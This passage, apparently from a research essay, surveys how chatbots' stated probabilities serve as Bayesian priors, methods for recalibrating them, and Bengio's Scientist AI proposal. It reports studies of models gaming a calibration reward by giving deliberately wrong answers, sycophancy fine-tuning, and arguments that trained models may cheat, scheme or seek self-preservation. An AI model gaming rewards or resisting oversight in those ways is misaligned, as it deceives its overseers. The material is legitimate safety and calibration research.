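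Since the chatbots' means contained some information and their spreads were unreliable, Zou and Liu suggest keeping the means and letting the data choose the spread. The method picks the spread under which the observed data are most probable. For uncorrelated features, this comes to

τ² = (average squared gap between the data's estimates and the chatbot's means) − σ²/n

or zero if that is negative. The last term is the gap that noise alone would produce. With 20 apiaries it is 0.04, so an average squared gap of 0.13 gives a spread of 0.3. If the gap is no larger than noise would explain, the method trusts the chatbot's means completely.

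Zou and Liu tested this on a simulated problem with random coefficients, so Claude's guesses were bound to be poor. Using Claude's own spreads raised the prediction loss by 0.095 compared with a prior of mean 0 and spread 1. Setting the spread from the data instead reduced this increase to 0.023. However, the comparison prior happened to suit the problem very well, and the adjusted prior did not raise the loss compared with a wider one.

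On the three datasets where the chatbots' priors had helped, the remedy raised error by 0.5% to 2.5%. It also uses the same 20 data points to assess the chatbot and to estimate the coefficients, which can make it rely too heavily on the chatbot. Its 90% intervals contained only 33% to 71% of the true coefficients, compared with at least 90% for the simple prior with a spread of 1.

A safer version mixes the chatbot's prior with a vague one and uses the data to set the weight of each. This cut the harm on the simulated problem to 0.010. On the 18 further datasets, its error was never more than 7.5% above that of the best alternative. But that comparison left out the strongest standard priors, so the 7.5% limit may not hold against them.

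Neither version would work for a single dispute about bees. A regression has several coefficients to compare with the chatbot's guesses, but a dispute between two theories involves only one probability, and there is no outcome yet to compare it with.

### How wrong the stated ranges are

In Zou and Liu's tests, the chatbots' 95% intervals contained from 10% to 100% of the true coefficients, depending on the dataset and model. These percentages are rough because each dataset had only 6 to 10 coefficients. Larger studies have found a similar problem.

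*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who had smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% intervals contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning effort. Larger models did better (43% for Claude Opus 4.5 against 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5), but more reasoning did not consistently improve the results.

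Hobor and colleagues largely corrected the intervals by using 30% of the questions to learn how much to widen them. They describe the widening as two- to five-fold, but under their formula the new interval extends two to five times the old interval's full width on each side of the estimate, which makes it 4 to 10 times as wide. The correction needs at least 15 questions with known answers for each model and subject.

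In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked models for full probability distributions over quantities such as the average weight of American adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. The models were overconfident about health and company finance but underconfident about jobs and pay, and their confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy. On average, a model's prior was only about as accurate as an estimate based on data from five randomly chosen people, companies or job ads. Combining the prior with a small sample usually improved the estimate.

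Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, had Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT each propose two sets of priors, one fairly narrow and one wide, for heart disease and for the strength of concrete, and assign a confidence level to each set. All three models got the direction of every effect right. For heart disease, all three assigned more confidence to the narrow set (60% to 65%), but Claude's and Gemini's narrow sets were further from the data on average than their wide ones.

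Gemini's narrow priors were the better ones for four of the six heart disease coefficients. They did worse on average because the prior for the effect of sex was badly wrong and far too narrow. The dataset may also be part of the reason, because age had a surprisingly weak effect in it. Doctors know that age raises the risk, so a prior that didn't fit the data on age may have been closer to the truth.

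In these studies, chat models predict the direction of an effect well and its size less well, and their stated confidence is the least reliable. This is a problem for anyone using them to weigh rival theories, because a theory's probability is a measure of how confident one is in it.

A model's stated prior may differ from the one it uses. Capstick and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo predict outcomes directly, then inferred the coefficients implied by its predictions. The implied coefficients differed from those it gave when asked, and were often close to zero. The model seemed to use only part of its information about the diseases when making predictions.

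### Would a base model do better?

Zou and Liu, Riegler, Hobor, Renda and their colleagues all questioned tuned models, as did Capstick and colleagues in their main experiments. With no base model for comparison, it is unclear whether the narrow intervals come from post-training, from the pretraining text or from the difficulty of turning knowledge into a standard deviation. The tendency to report each feature's effect by itself could easily come from pretraining, since people write "smoking raises the risk of heart disease" far more often than they write about smoking with six other variables held fixed.

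Base models are hard to test in this way. The request is long, and the reply has to give two numbers per feature, in the right units and in a machine-readable format. Even a small tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B, misread the units so badly that Renda and colleagues dropped it from their main results. A base model would need worked examples of the format, which would have to contain means and spreads. If every example had a spread of 0.2, the model would probably produce spreads close to 0.2, which would reflect the researcher's prior instead of the model's.

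Evidence on stated confidence in general is limited. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the confidence that models express in words with their token probabilities. The correlation was 0.26 for base models and practically zero for tuned ones, whose values on both measures often clustered near the top. The paper warns that this doesn't make base models reliable, and 0.26 is a low correlation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a finding by Tian and colleagues that stated numbers can be better calibrated than token probabilities, but it applies only to tuned models.

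A fairer test would measure a base model's uncertainty by the spread of its completions, rather than by asking it for a spread. The model could complete a sentence such as "the standardized coefficient was" a few hundred times, after examples with widely varying coefficients. Repeating this with the tuned version would show how much post-training had narrowed the range. The completions would still reflect published coefficients, and journals prefer large effects to small ones.

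## Correcting a tuned model's confidence

A tuned model follows instructions and usually gets more answers right than its base model, so it would be convenient to keep it and correct only its probabilities. Researchers have tried using the base model's confidence, adding calibration to the training reward, and learning a correction from questions with known answers. How much these methods can help depends on what is wrong with the probabilities.

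### Ranking claims and attaching the right number

A model may fail to give true claims higher probabilities than false ones. Or it may rank them well and still attach the wrong numbers. The Brier score mixes these two faults, but a standard formula, derived in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), separates them. Group the claims by stated probability. Group *k* holds a share *w*ₖ of the claims, all with the stated probability *p*ₖ, and a fraction *q*ₖ of them are true. If *q̄* is the fraction of all claims that are true, then

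Brier score = Σ wₖ(pₖ − qₖ)² − Σ wₖ(qₖ − q̄)² + q̄(1 − q̄)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second measures how well the groups separate true claims from false ones, so a large value is good. The last term depends only on how many of the claims are true.

Suppose a chatbot assigns probabilities to 100 claims. It gives 99% to 60 of them, of which 48 are true, and 90% to the other 40, of which 12 are true. Its Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.35, of which 0.166 comes from miscalibration. A base model gives 70% to 50 of the same claims, of which 35 are true, and 50% to the rest, of which 25 are true. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.23. Replacing the chatbot's 99% with 80% and its 90% with 30%, to match the share of claims that were true, lowers its score to 0.18, which is better than the base model's. A fair comparison therefore requires recalibrating both models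 first.

Recalibration of this kind keeps the claims in the same order of confidence, so it can't improve a poor ranking. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 is guessing). *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) found that more accurate chat models were no better calibrated but ranked their answers better, with an AUROC of 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts the typical range on factual questions at 0.70 to 0.85. But at 0.71, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold about half of its right answers to get its error rate down to 5%.

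### Borrowing the base model's confidence

BaseCal, which Tan and colleagues published in January 2026, leaves the tuned model's answers alone and replaces only the confidence. In the simpler version, the tuned model answers a question, and the base model then reads the same question and answer. The confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's *T* tokens:

confidence = (1/T) × Σ p_base(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

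Using the base model to correct a tuned model's confidence requires running a second model of the same size on every answer. A version that takes less computation uses the tuned model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes at each token just before its output layer turns them into probabilities. Tan and colleagues run both models on the same questions and answers and fit a linear map, *Wh* + *b*, that turns the tuned model's hidden state *h* into the base model's. After that, the correction adds only the map and the base model's output layer to the tuned model. Fitting the map doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and it doesn't change either model's weights.

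The table shows the ECE for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions and MMLU. The last column gives a temperature fitted to labeled answers.

| Questions | Tuned model alone | Base model rereads the answer | Linear map | Temperature, with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.246 | 0.249 | 0.046 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.187 | 0.209 | 0.093 |
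| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.296 | 0.313 | 0.091 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Averaged over these datasets and three model families, rereading cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.16, and the map cut it to 0.19. The map's success suggests that much of the model's information about uncertainty survives post-training in a form that a simple transformation can recover. Size also helped on TriviaQA, where the ECE after rereading was 0.112 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.044 for the 72B model.

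The middle rows are much less encouraging. On WebQuestions and SQuAD, the reread confidences for Llama had Brier scores of 0.27 and 0.28, worse than the 0.25 one gets by always saying 50%. This may be because the base model is judging another model's answers, while the evidence that base models are calibrated mostly concerns their own. The average token probability is also a strange measure of confidence. If the base model gives 0.2 to the first token of a four-token name and 1.0 to the other three, the average is 0.80, although the whole name has a probability of 0.20. BaseCal scores for two rival theories can therefore add up to more than 1, so they would have to be converted before they could serve as priors.

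The map carries over to new questions. When Tan and colleagues fitted it on one set of factual questions and tested it on another, its ECE hardly changed on average, while the labeled temperature's ECE rose by 0.089. But the temperature started with a much lower ECE. Judging by the figures for Llama, a temperature fitted on a different dataset would still have an average ECE of roughly 0.15 to 0.18, compared with about 0.20 for the map.

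### Fitting a temperature where the two models agree

An earlier method also uses the base model but adjusts only the tuned model's temperature. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) choose the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities for the options of a multiple-choice question as close as possible to the base model's, measured by KL divergence. This requires no answer key.

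A temperature fitted to match the tuned model to the base model comes out too high if the fit includes questions on which the two models favour different answers. Suppose the tuned model gives option B 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01. If the base model gives B 0.70 and each of the others 0.10, a temperature of about 2.35 makes the two match. Now suppose the base model favours A and gives B only 0.20. Raising the temperature lowers the tuned model's probability for B towards 0.25, but never below it. The best fit is therefore an infinite temperature, which gives all four options equal probability. A modest number of such questions can raise the shared temperature enough to make the tuned model badly underconfident.

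The base model's 0.20 also answers the wrong question. Its 0.60 for A may be a fair estimate of how often it is right when it picks A, but post-training usually raises accuracy, so when the models disagree, the tuned model's B will tend to be right more often than the base model's probabilities suggest. Luo, Wang and colleagues therefore drop every question on which the models choose different answers. (Their proof says that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an even share. That is true if the tuned model rates the other options equally, as here, but not in every case.)

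On MMLU, the method cut the ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B from 0.237 to 0.086. Fitting a temperature to the small labeled set available for each subject did slightly worse, at 0.097. The base model can come from a different developer than the tuned model. With the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference, GPT-4o's ECE on medical exam questions fell from 0.212 to 0.070. The method is therefore one of the few ways to use a base model with a closed chatbot, as long as the chatbot's developer still provides token probabilities.

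In the comparison by Tan and colleagues on MMLU, rereading by the base model did better for all three models, for example 0.039 against 0.070 for Qwen2.5 7B. A single temperature softens the confidence in every answer by the same rule, while rereading can lower it for one answer and leave it unchanged for another. The temperature is also fitted only on cases where the models agree, then applied to cases where they disagree. Knowing which model's probability to use matters most in those cases, such as when the chatbot rates a theory as likely and the base model doesn't.

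### Adding calibration to the reward

Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers pushes a model towards certainty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), has the model reason, answer, and then write down a confidence *q*. With *c* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

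reward = c − (q − c)²

If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states a probability *q*, the average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*². This is highest when *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its real chance of being right. If answer A has a 60% chance and B has 40%, choosing A and stating 0.60 gives an average reward of 0.36. Choosing A and stating 0.98 gives 0.22, and choosing B and stating 0.40 gives 0.16.

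They trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the remaining text would often be too little to justify a confident answer. The table also shows the average over six other datasets.

| Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
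|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, asked for a number | 39.7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR improved the ranking of answers as well as the confidence values, with almost no loss of accuracy. Changing the temperature could not have improved the ranking. RLCR did less well on math, where its ECE of 0.10 only matched the separate classifier's, and the classifier ranked answers better (0.78 against 0.67). A short round of SFT before the math training fixed the ranking, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

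An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still high. Damani and colleagues also added up the model's confidence in its different answers to the same question. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but above 100% on other datasets, so the model can still be confident in several contradictory answers. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports that another round of calibration learning lowers RLCR models' Brier scores further.

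If the confidence penalty is too large relative to the reward for correctness, a model can score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out when this happens in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 scores 0. If the Brier term has double weight, an honest attempt with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest attempt averages more than 0 only if the model has at least about a 65% chance of being right.

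On the easier problems in a hard math set, Qwen 2.5 3B got about half right when trained with the RLCR reward and practically none with the double-weight version. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the double weight got 53% of the easiest questions and 10% of the hardest right, compared with 63% and 21% when trained on correctness alone. Sometimes it wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The double weight did no harm on another math dataset, so a developer could easily miss the loss of accuracy.

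### Confidence before and after reasoning

A prior should come before the evidence, but a model trained with RLCR states its confidence only at the end. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026), a method from Cohere published in June, trains the model to state one confidence before it starts reasoning and another after it has answered. During training, the model attempts each problem several times. The first confidence is scored against the share of those attempts that succeed, and the second against whether that particular attempt succeeded. Each earns a reward of 1 minus the squared error, on top of the rewards for a right answer and a valid format.

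On math problems like those in training, the final confidence of a 7-billion-parameter model had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.092 for RLCR and 0.211 for ordinary reinforcement learning. Its accuracy was 78.0%, about a percentage point below ordinary reinforcement learning. These figures slightly overstate performance, because the researchers chose each method's best checkpoint using the same problems they report results on. The calibration advantage also held on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where the ECE was 0.093 against 0.149 for RLCR, and on TriviaQA, where it was 0.082 against 0.161. When the researchers swapped the targets of the two numbers, calibration got worse on all three unfamiliar datasets.

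CALIBER has problems of its own. If all the rewards apply from the start, the first number collapses to a handful of values and never recovers, so the 7B model spent 400 of its 500 training steps on that number alone. On SimpleQA, where the 7B model and a 30B one each got only about 5% right, their ECEs were still 0.30 and 0.40. On GPQA, the 7B model was well calibrated, but its confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.585. A rival method showed the same problem in extreme form on the math problems, with an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, because it had learned to state nearly the same confidence every time.

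The first number estimates how likely the model is to answer the question correctly, whichever answer it gives, so it isn't a prior over theories either. A model's estimate that it has a 60% chance of correctly naming what is killing the bees can be accurate even if the model hasn't assigned a probability to the pesticide or the parasite.

### Correction on labeled answers

Developers can correct a model's stated confidence without retraining it if they have enough questions with known answers. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) did this with isotonic regression, which replaces each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at about that level and never reverses the order of two answers ranked by confidence. For example, if answers given at 95% confidence were right 20% of the time, 95% becomes 20%.

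They tested this on SimpleQA, using both the ECE and their own score. A right answer with confidence *s* scores *s*, a wrong one scores *s* + ln(1 − *s*), and declining to answer scores 0. A wrong answer at 99% confidence therefore scores about −3.6. The last column below is calculated from each model's overall accuracy on SimpleQA and shows what the model would score if it stated that accuracy as its confidence every time.

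| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Score before | Score after | Score for a constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.886 | 0.036 | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.642 | 0.060 | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 0.607 | 0.017 | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.681 | 0.015 | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 0.841 | 0.018 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

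The corrected scores are about what a model would get by giving every answer a 20% chance of being right (9% for the weaker models), although the ECE column suggests complete success. The correction removed the harm done by miscalibrated confidence, but the original confidences held little information about which answers were more likely to be right.

A prompt without labels also helped a good deal. When Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues asked for three candidate answers with probabilities and took the most probable one, Llama's score rose from −2.97 to −0.25, and the other four models improved too. It is probably better to ask a chatbot about a theory and its rivals in the same prompt.

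### Recalibrating both models before comparing them

Most comparisons of base and tuned models, including those in the exam studies, use uncorrected probabilities. A fairer comparison would correct both models first, and Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, comes closest to this. Sahoo took Qwen3 8B, a copy trained on correct trivia answers and a copy rewarded for agreeing with planted wrong answers, and fitted the same kind of correction to each on 200 MMLU questions. On 800 other questions, the correction reduced the ECE to 0.060 for the original, 0.037 for the trivia copy and 0.042 for the agreeable copy. The original was therefore the worst calibrated after correction, although the differences between the uncorrected models were not statistically significant. The experiment doesn't settle whether a pretrained model or its tuned version gives better probabilities,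 because it reports ECE instead of Brier scores and the original, which Sahoo calls the base model, appears to be the instruction-tuned release.

Figures from two other papers allow a rough comparison between a base model and a recalibrated tuned model. On MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a Brier score of 0.123 for the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and 0.143 for the tuned version. Luo, Wang and colleagues also got 0.143 for the tuned version of its predecessor, Llama 3 70B, and their temperature lowered it to 0.120. If the two tuned models are as similar as their matching scores suggest, recalibration eliminates the base model's advantage. The base model was already close to calibrated, so it would have gained less from recalibration.

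Tan and colleagues make a cleaner comparison because they measure both models' confidence in the same answers. On TriviaQA, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B had a Brier score of 0.170 with a temperature fitted on labeled data, and the base model had 0.172. Both were well calibrated there, so they must have separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well. On MMLU, the base model's confidence was clearly better, at 0.147 against 0.202. So rescaling the tuned model's confidence sometimes removes the base model's advantage and sometimes doesn't, and comparing ECE alone doesn't show which is the case.

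### Corrections for questions nobody has settled

All these methods need either correct answers or a base model that is already calibrated on the subject. When a question is still in dispute, nobody knows the correct answer or can check the base model's calibration.

A correction learned on another subject may be no safer than a temperature learned on one. In tests by Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, GPT-4o's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.035 on a medical exam and 0.705 on SimpleQA. Suppose a chatbot gives the pesticide theory a probability of 0.98. A correction learned on the exam might change this to 0.85, and one learned on SimpleQA might change it to 0.20. After the survey that favors the parasite theory 10 to 1, the parasite theory's probability would be 0.64 with the first correction and 0.98 with the second.

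Using the base model's confidence to correct the tuned model's requires no labels, and it has worked in at least one difficult case. On TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, Luo, Wang and colleagues cut the ECE of the tuned Qwen2.5 32B from 0.31 to 0.05 by asking whether its answers were correct and fitting a temperature to the base model's replies. But people have already debunked those misconceptions, often in the training text. If most writers wrongly blame pesticides, the base model may well share their error, and BaseCal would then repeat it with lower confidence.

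The best evidence on transfer between scientific subjects comes from Igoe and colleagues, who also trained an open model, Qwen3 30B, on their biological hypotheses. Their best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUROC of 0.82, much better than frontier models without this training. They then trained on two areas of biology and tested on the third. The model kept 70% of its Brier score gain when drug effects in cancer cells were held out, but only 26% when links between genes and traits were. Training on the other areas improved the model's calibration in the held-out area but not its ability to rank hypotheses.

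The part of the correction that carried over did so partly because the hypotheses were split evenly between true and false. A model that had learned to keep its average confidence near 50% would look calibrated in all three areas. Theories that scientists still dispute may not be evenly split.

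## The Scientist AI proposal, which starts from neither checkpoint

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to train a new kind of model that outputs the probability that a statement is true. His design, called Scientist AI, would avoid existing language models altogether. LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build it.

Bengio and colleagues (2025) described a system made up of a world model, which generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine, which uses the theories to answer questions. The system would have no goals of its own. Scientists could use it for research, and it could also act as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other AI systems. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, worked out the mathematics for a neural network called the Predictor, which takes a statement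 and a context and returns a probability.

### Why the design needs a prior over theories

Several theories usually fit the same data but imply different outcomes, so a prediction has to average over them. Suppose an AI agent that manages beehives proposes a treatment against parasites. If parasites are killing the bees, the treatment has a 2% chance of destroying the colony. If a pesticide has already weakened the bees, the chance is 40%. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.98 to the parasite theory and 0.02 to the pesticide theory should put the overall risk at 2.8%. With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, the risk is 17%. A guardrail with a 10% limit would allow the treatment in the first case and block it in the second.

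Scientist AI would get these weights from Bayes's rule. It starts from a prior over theories, P₀, and updates it on a fixed dataset of *n* observations, Dₙ:

Pₙ(theory) = P₀(theory | Dₙ)

The theories are causal models, meaning programs that compute each fact about the world from its causes and some randomness. Training minimizes an objective that reaches zero only when the Predictor's answers match Pₙ. It must not reward the Predictor for what happens after people act on its answers. Bengio explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a system rewarded for accurate predictions in the future could do better by making the world easier to predict.

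A statement is true or false no matter how else it could be worded, so two wordings of the pesticide theory don't compete for probability the way they do when a language model scores text.

### A prior that favors short theories

Bengio and colleagues want a prior that is broad and neutral. Their example is a prior that falls exponentially with the length of a theory's description. In the standard version, a theory that takes *L* bits to write down gets

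P₀(theory) ∝ 2^(−L)

so every extra bit halves its prior.

Such a prior would work well in the number game, where the arbitrary list "2, 8, 16 or 64" fits the examples about 9 times as well as the rule "powers of two". Specifying four numbers out of 100 takes about 22 bits. If the language can express "powers of two" in 10 bits, that rule starts out 4,096 times as probable as the list and is still over 400 times as probable after accounting for the examples.

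But the lengths depend on the language. In a language that needs 25 bits for "powers of two", the arbitrary list starts out 8 times as probable and ends up 75 times as probable. A program can translate one general programming language into another, so lengths in the two languages differ by no more than the length of a translation program. Enough data will outweigh any fixed difference, but the amount needed may be large. A difference of 20 bits changes the prior odds by a factor of about a million, while a survey that favors the parasite theory 10 to 1 provides only 3.3 bits of evidence.

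Bengio and colleagues allow theories of any length in natural language, mathematics and code, without choosing an encoding, and rely on data to correct the prior. This requires every causal model to start with a nonzero probability, and the dataset to eventually reveal as much about the right model as observation ever could. They also concede that their formal notion of neutrality holds only "up to the evenness of the prior". Relying on data is a decent answer in physics, where there is a huge amount of it, but helps much less in a dispute that depends on one or two surveys.

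### "Someone claimed X" and "X is true"

Most of the text that language models train on consists of people's claims. In Scientist AI's data, a step called epistemic contextualization would first separate claims from facts. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements count as factual observations. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record of who said something, where and when. For example, the data would contain the true statement that the Flat Earth Society claimed in its FAQ in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, rather than the claim itself.

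The claim itself becomes a latent variable, which the data don't settle and the Predictor has to estimate. Whenever a text asserts X, its possible explanations must include "X is true". The network therefore has to give X a probability, even in fields like psychology, where the data contain little besides claims.

A user can then ask about X in the same form that the data use for verified facts. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this is the main reason to include verified facts. A theorem doesn't help predict how people behave, but it gives the network an example of a statement about the world, as opposed to a statement about what somebody said.

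Suppose ten texts discuss the dead bees, and nine of them blame a pesticide. A model that predicts text should give a probability of about 90% that the next such text blames a pesticide. If the ten texts are typical of what people write, this prediction is well calibrated.

Now suppose all nine copied the same newspaper, which is right 70% of the time. Starting from an even prior and ignoring the tenth text, we get

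posterior odds = (0.5/0.5) × (0.7/0.3) = 7/3

which is a probability of 0.70. The copies add nothing, because they would say the same thing whether or not the newspaper was right. If the tenth text comes from an independent source that is just as reliable and denies the claim, the probability falls to 0.50. Treating the nine texts as independent reports would be a much worse mistake than answering 0.90, since it would give odds of about 2,000 to 1.

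The Predictor can infer the copying through a Bayesian calculation. Suppose there is a 50% prior chance that the texts are copies and a 50% chance that they are independent reports, each right 70% of the time. Nine independent reports would all name the pesticide as the cause only 4% of the time if it were the cause, and almost never if it weren't. Because copies always agree, finding nine texts in agreement raises the probability of copying to 96%. The probability that the pesticide is the cause is then 71%.

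A base model can therefore be calibrated about text but wrong about the world, and pretraining rewards only the former. The Predictor could in principle give both probabilities, 0.90 for what the next text will say and about 0.70 for the claim about the pesticide. Bengio and colleagues argue that the labeled data keep all the information needed to predict text.

It is less clear how often base models make this mistake. Bengio said in the interview that current models would start producing the claim that the Earth is flat if it were repeated often enough. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that they mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio largely agreed, and pointed instead to errors that most people share, such as the biases behind discrimination. He also thinks that current models probably represent the truth internally, in which case the problem is extracting it. Asking a base model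 to continue an encyclopedia article instead of a forum post may well help, but the answer is still a prediction of what an encyclopedia would contain.

### The case against each checkpoint

Bengio objects to pretraining because it teaches a model to imitate people. He argues in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that people wrote the training text while pursuing goals, so a model that reproduces the text's patterns picks up those goals, perhaps including self-preservation. A model that imitates people also answers questions as a person would, and people can be mistaken or dishonest.

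This counts against the base model, and also against every later checkpoint, since post-training starts from the base model's weights. SFT adds more imitation, this time of example answers.

Training on human approval is open to objection because raters can be flattered or deceived. Bengio notes that text telling people what they want to hear often scores better than the truth. This objection applies to models trained with RLHF or DPO, whose probabilities partly reflect what raters like, but not to purely pretrained models. However, many recent base models were trained on text written by chatbots, so they may have some of the same biases.

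Bengio distrusts reinforcement learning even when the reward comes from checking answers rather than from people's approval, because a model that learns to seek rewards may cheat or pursue goals nobody gave it.

Much of this argument is about safety, and part of it doesn't matter to someone who only wants a prior. A model with an unwanted drive to preserve itself might still give good probabilities about an unrelated subject, such as bees. The relevant problem for priors is that a base model's probabilities mix up what is true with what people say. A tuned model's probabilities have the same fault, plus a bias towards what people like to hear. On this argument the base model is the better of the two, and Bengio seems to agree. When asked about building a version of Scientist AI on top of an existing model, he suggested starting with the base model instead of one that had been through reinforcement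 learning.

The full Scientist AI proposal starts from neither a base model nor an instruction-tuned one. According to Remark 3.27 of the 2026 paper, the Predictor "is not initialized from a pre-trained LLM", because the safety guarantees depend on training with contextualized data. An ordinary pretrained model has already learned from trillions of tokens of text in which claims are not separated from facts.

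The safety proof gives another reason to start from scratch. It assumes that dangerous predictors are rare among networks at the start of training, and that training doesn't make them much more common among networks that fit the target equally well. The first assumption is plausible if the initial weights are random, but harder to defend for a network that has already learned to imitate people, including people who scheme.

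In the same remark, Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment that starts from a pretrained model and trains it further with the Scientist AI objective and contextualized data. They think the results could be evidence for the safety and accuracy of their approach. In the interview, Bengio said such a model would lose the mathematical guarantee but would probably be fine anyway.

### A posterior that nobody can compute

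Calculating Pₙ exactly would require weighing every possible causal model against the whole dataset, which is impossible in practice. Bengio and colleagues accept this, and their accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. The 2025 paper puts the point more optimistically, saying that the training problem has a single best solution and that more computing power brings the system closer to it.

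The proposal also includes a second trained component, the Explainer, to improve the approximation. Given a question, the Explainer suggests a few statements that would help answer it. The Predictor estimates how probable these are and what would follow from them, and the system averages the results. In the example with nine texts, the Explainer might suggest "these texts copy one source". The Predictor would ideally give this statement a probability of 0.96. It would then give the pesticide theory a probability of 0.70 if the statement is true and more than 0.99 if it is false, for a weighted average of 0.71.

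The Scientist AI proposal recommends safety margins for the remaining error. If the Predictor's answer is 0.70 and its error is at most 0.05, the exact posterior lies between 0.65 and 0.75. When the uncertainty is too large, the system can decline to answer.

It isn't clear how much these replies help someone who wants a prior. A margin is useful only if you know the size of the error, and Bengio and colleagues leave measuring it to future work. Declining to answer makes sense for a guardrail, which can block an action when the answer is uncertain, but it leaves a researcher without a prior.

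The Explainer can also miss hypotheses, as a language model can when it lists them. The system must consider whether every claim in a text is true, so it considers theories that someone has written down. If the bees are dying of something nobody has suggested, the Explainer has to come up with it on its own. A user could ask the Predictor about that cause directly, but only after thinking of it.

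### What the accuracy argument assumes

In the 2026 paper, the argument that the Predictor would be accurate rests on several explicit assumptions. One is that at least one of the causal models under consideration is exactly right. Bengio and colleagues defend this by pointing out that one can write every known scientific model as a program.

They also assume that facts about the world will explain most of what people say. They argue that a single fact can explain many texts. If a chemical kills bees, that fact would explain laboratory reports, beekeepers' complaints and a ban in another country, while a model without it would need a separate explanation for each.

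This is convincing when the evidence comes from many independent sources. It is less convincing when everyone repeats one newspaper, because "reporters copy each other" then explains the texts nearly as well as the pesticide does. In that case, a good Predictor would keep the posterior fairly close to the prior. So separating claims from facts can stop the Predictor from mistaking popularity for evidence, but without more evidence its answer still depends mainly on which theory has the shorter description, and therefore on the encoding.

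Another assumption is that factual questions will keep their intended meaning in fields where the training data contain few verified facts. A network that learned the factual form mostly from proofs and program outputs would have to apply it to history or psychology. Bengio and colleagues reply that a misreading of a statement would fit badly with the statement's paraphrases, translations and contradictions, so training should favor the right meaning. In the interview, Bengio said that if the network failed to generalize, it would give probabilities far from 0 and 1. That failure would be harmless, but neural networks are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs, and according to the 2026 paper itself, a network's quick answers can be brittle on such inputs.

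The most important assumption is that training brings the Predictor close to Pₙ on nearly all the questions people ask it. From this, the paper proves in a few lines that the Predictor will rarely be very confident when Pₙ isn't. The proof is correct, but most of what a skeptic would doubt is already in the assumption. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that even a Predictor that matched Pₙ perfectly could be wrong about the world if the prior were bad or the data insufficient.

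The Scientist AI proposal describes the assumptions about facts and meaning as premises to test, and suggests how. Researchers could ask about the same claim in the factual form and the "someone said" form, reword or translate it, and check that contradictory statements don't both get high probabilities. Today's chatbots would do badly on the last check, since their confidence in the four options of an exam question can add up to more than 200%.

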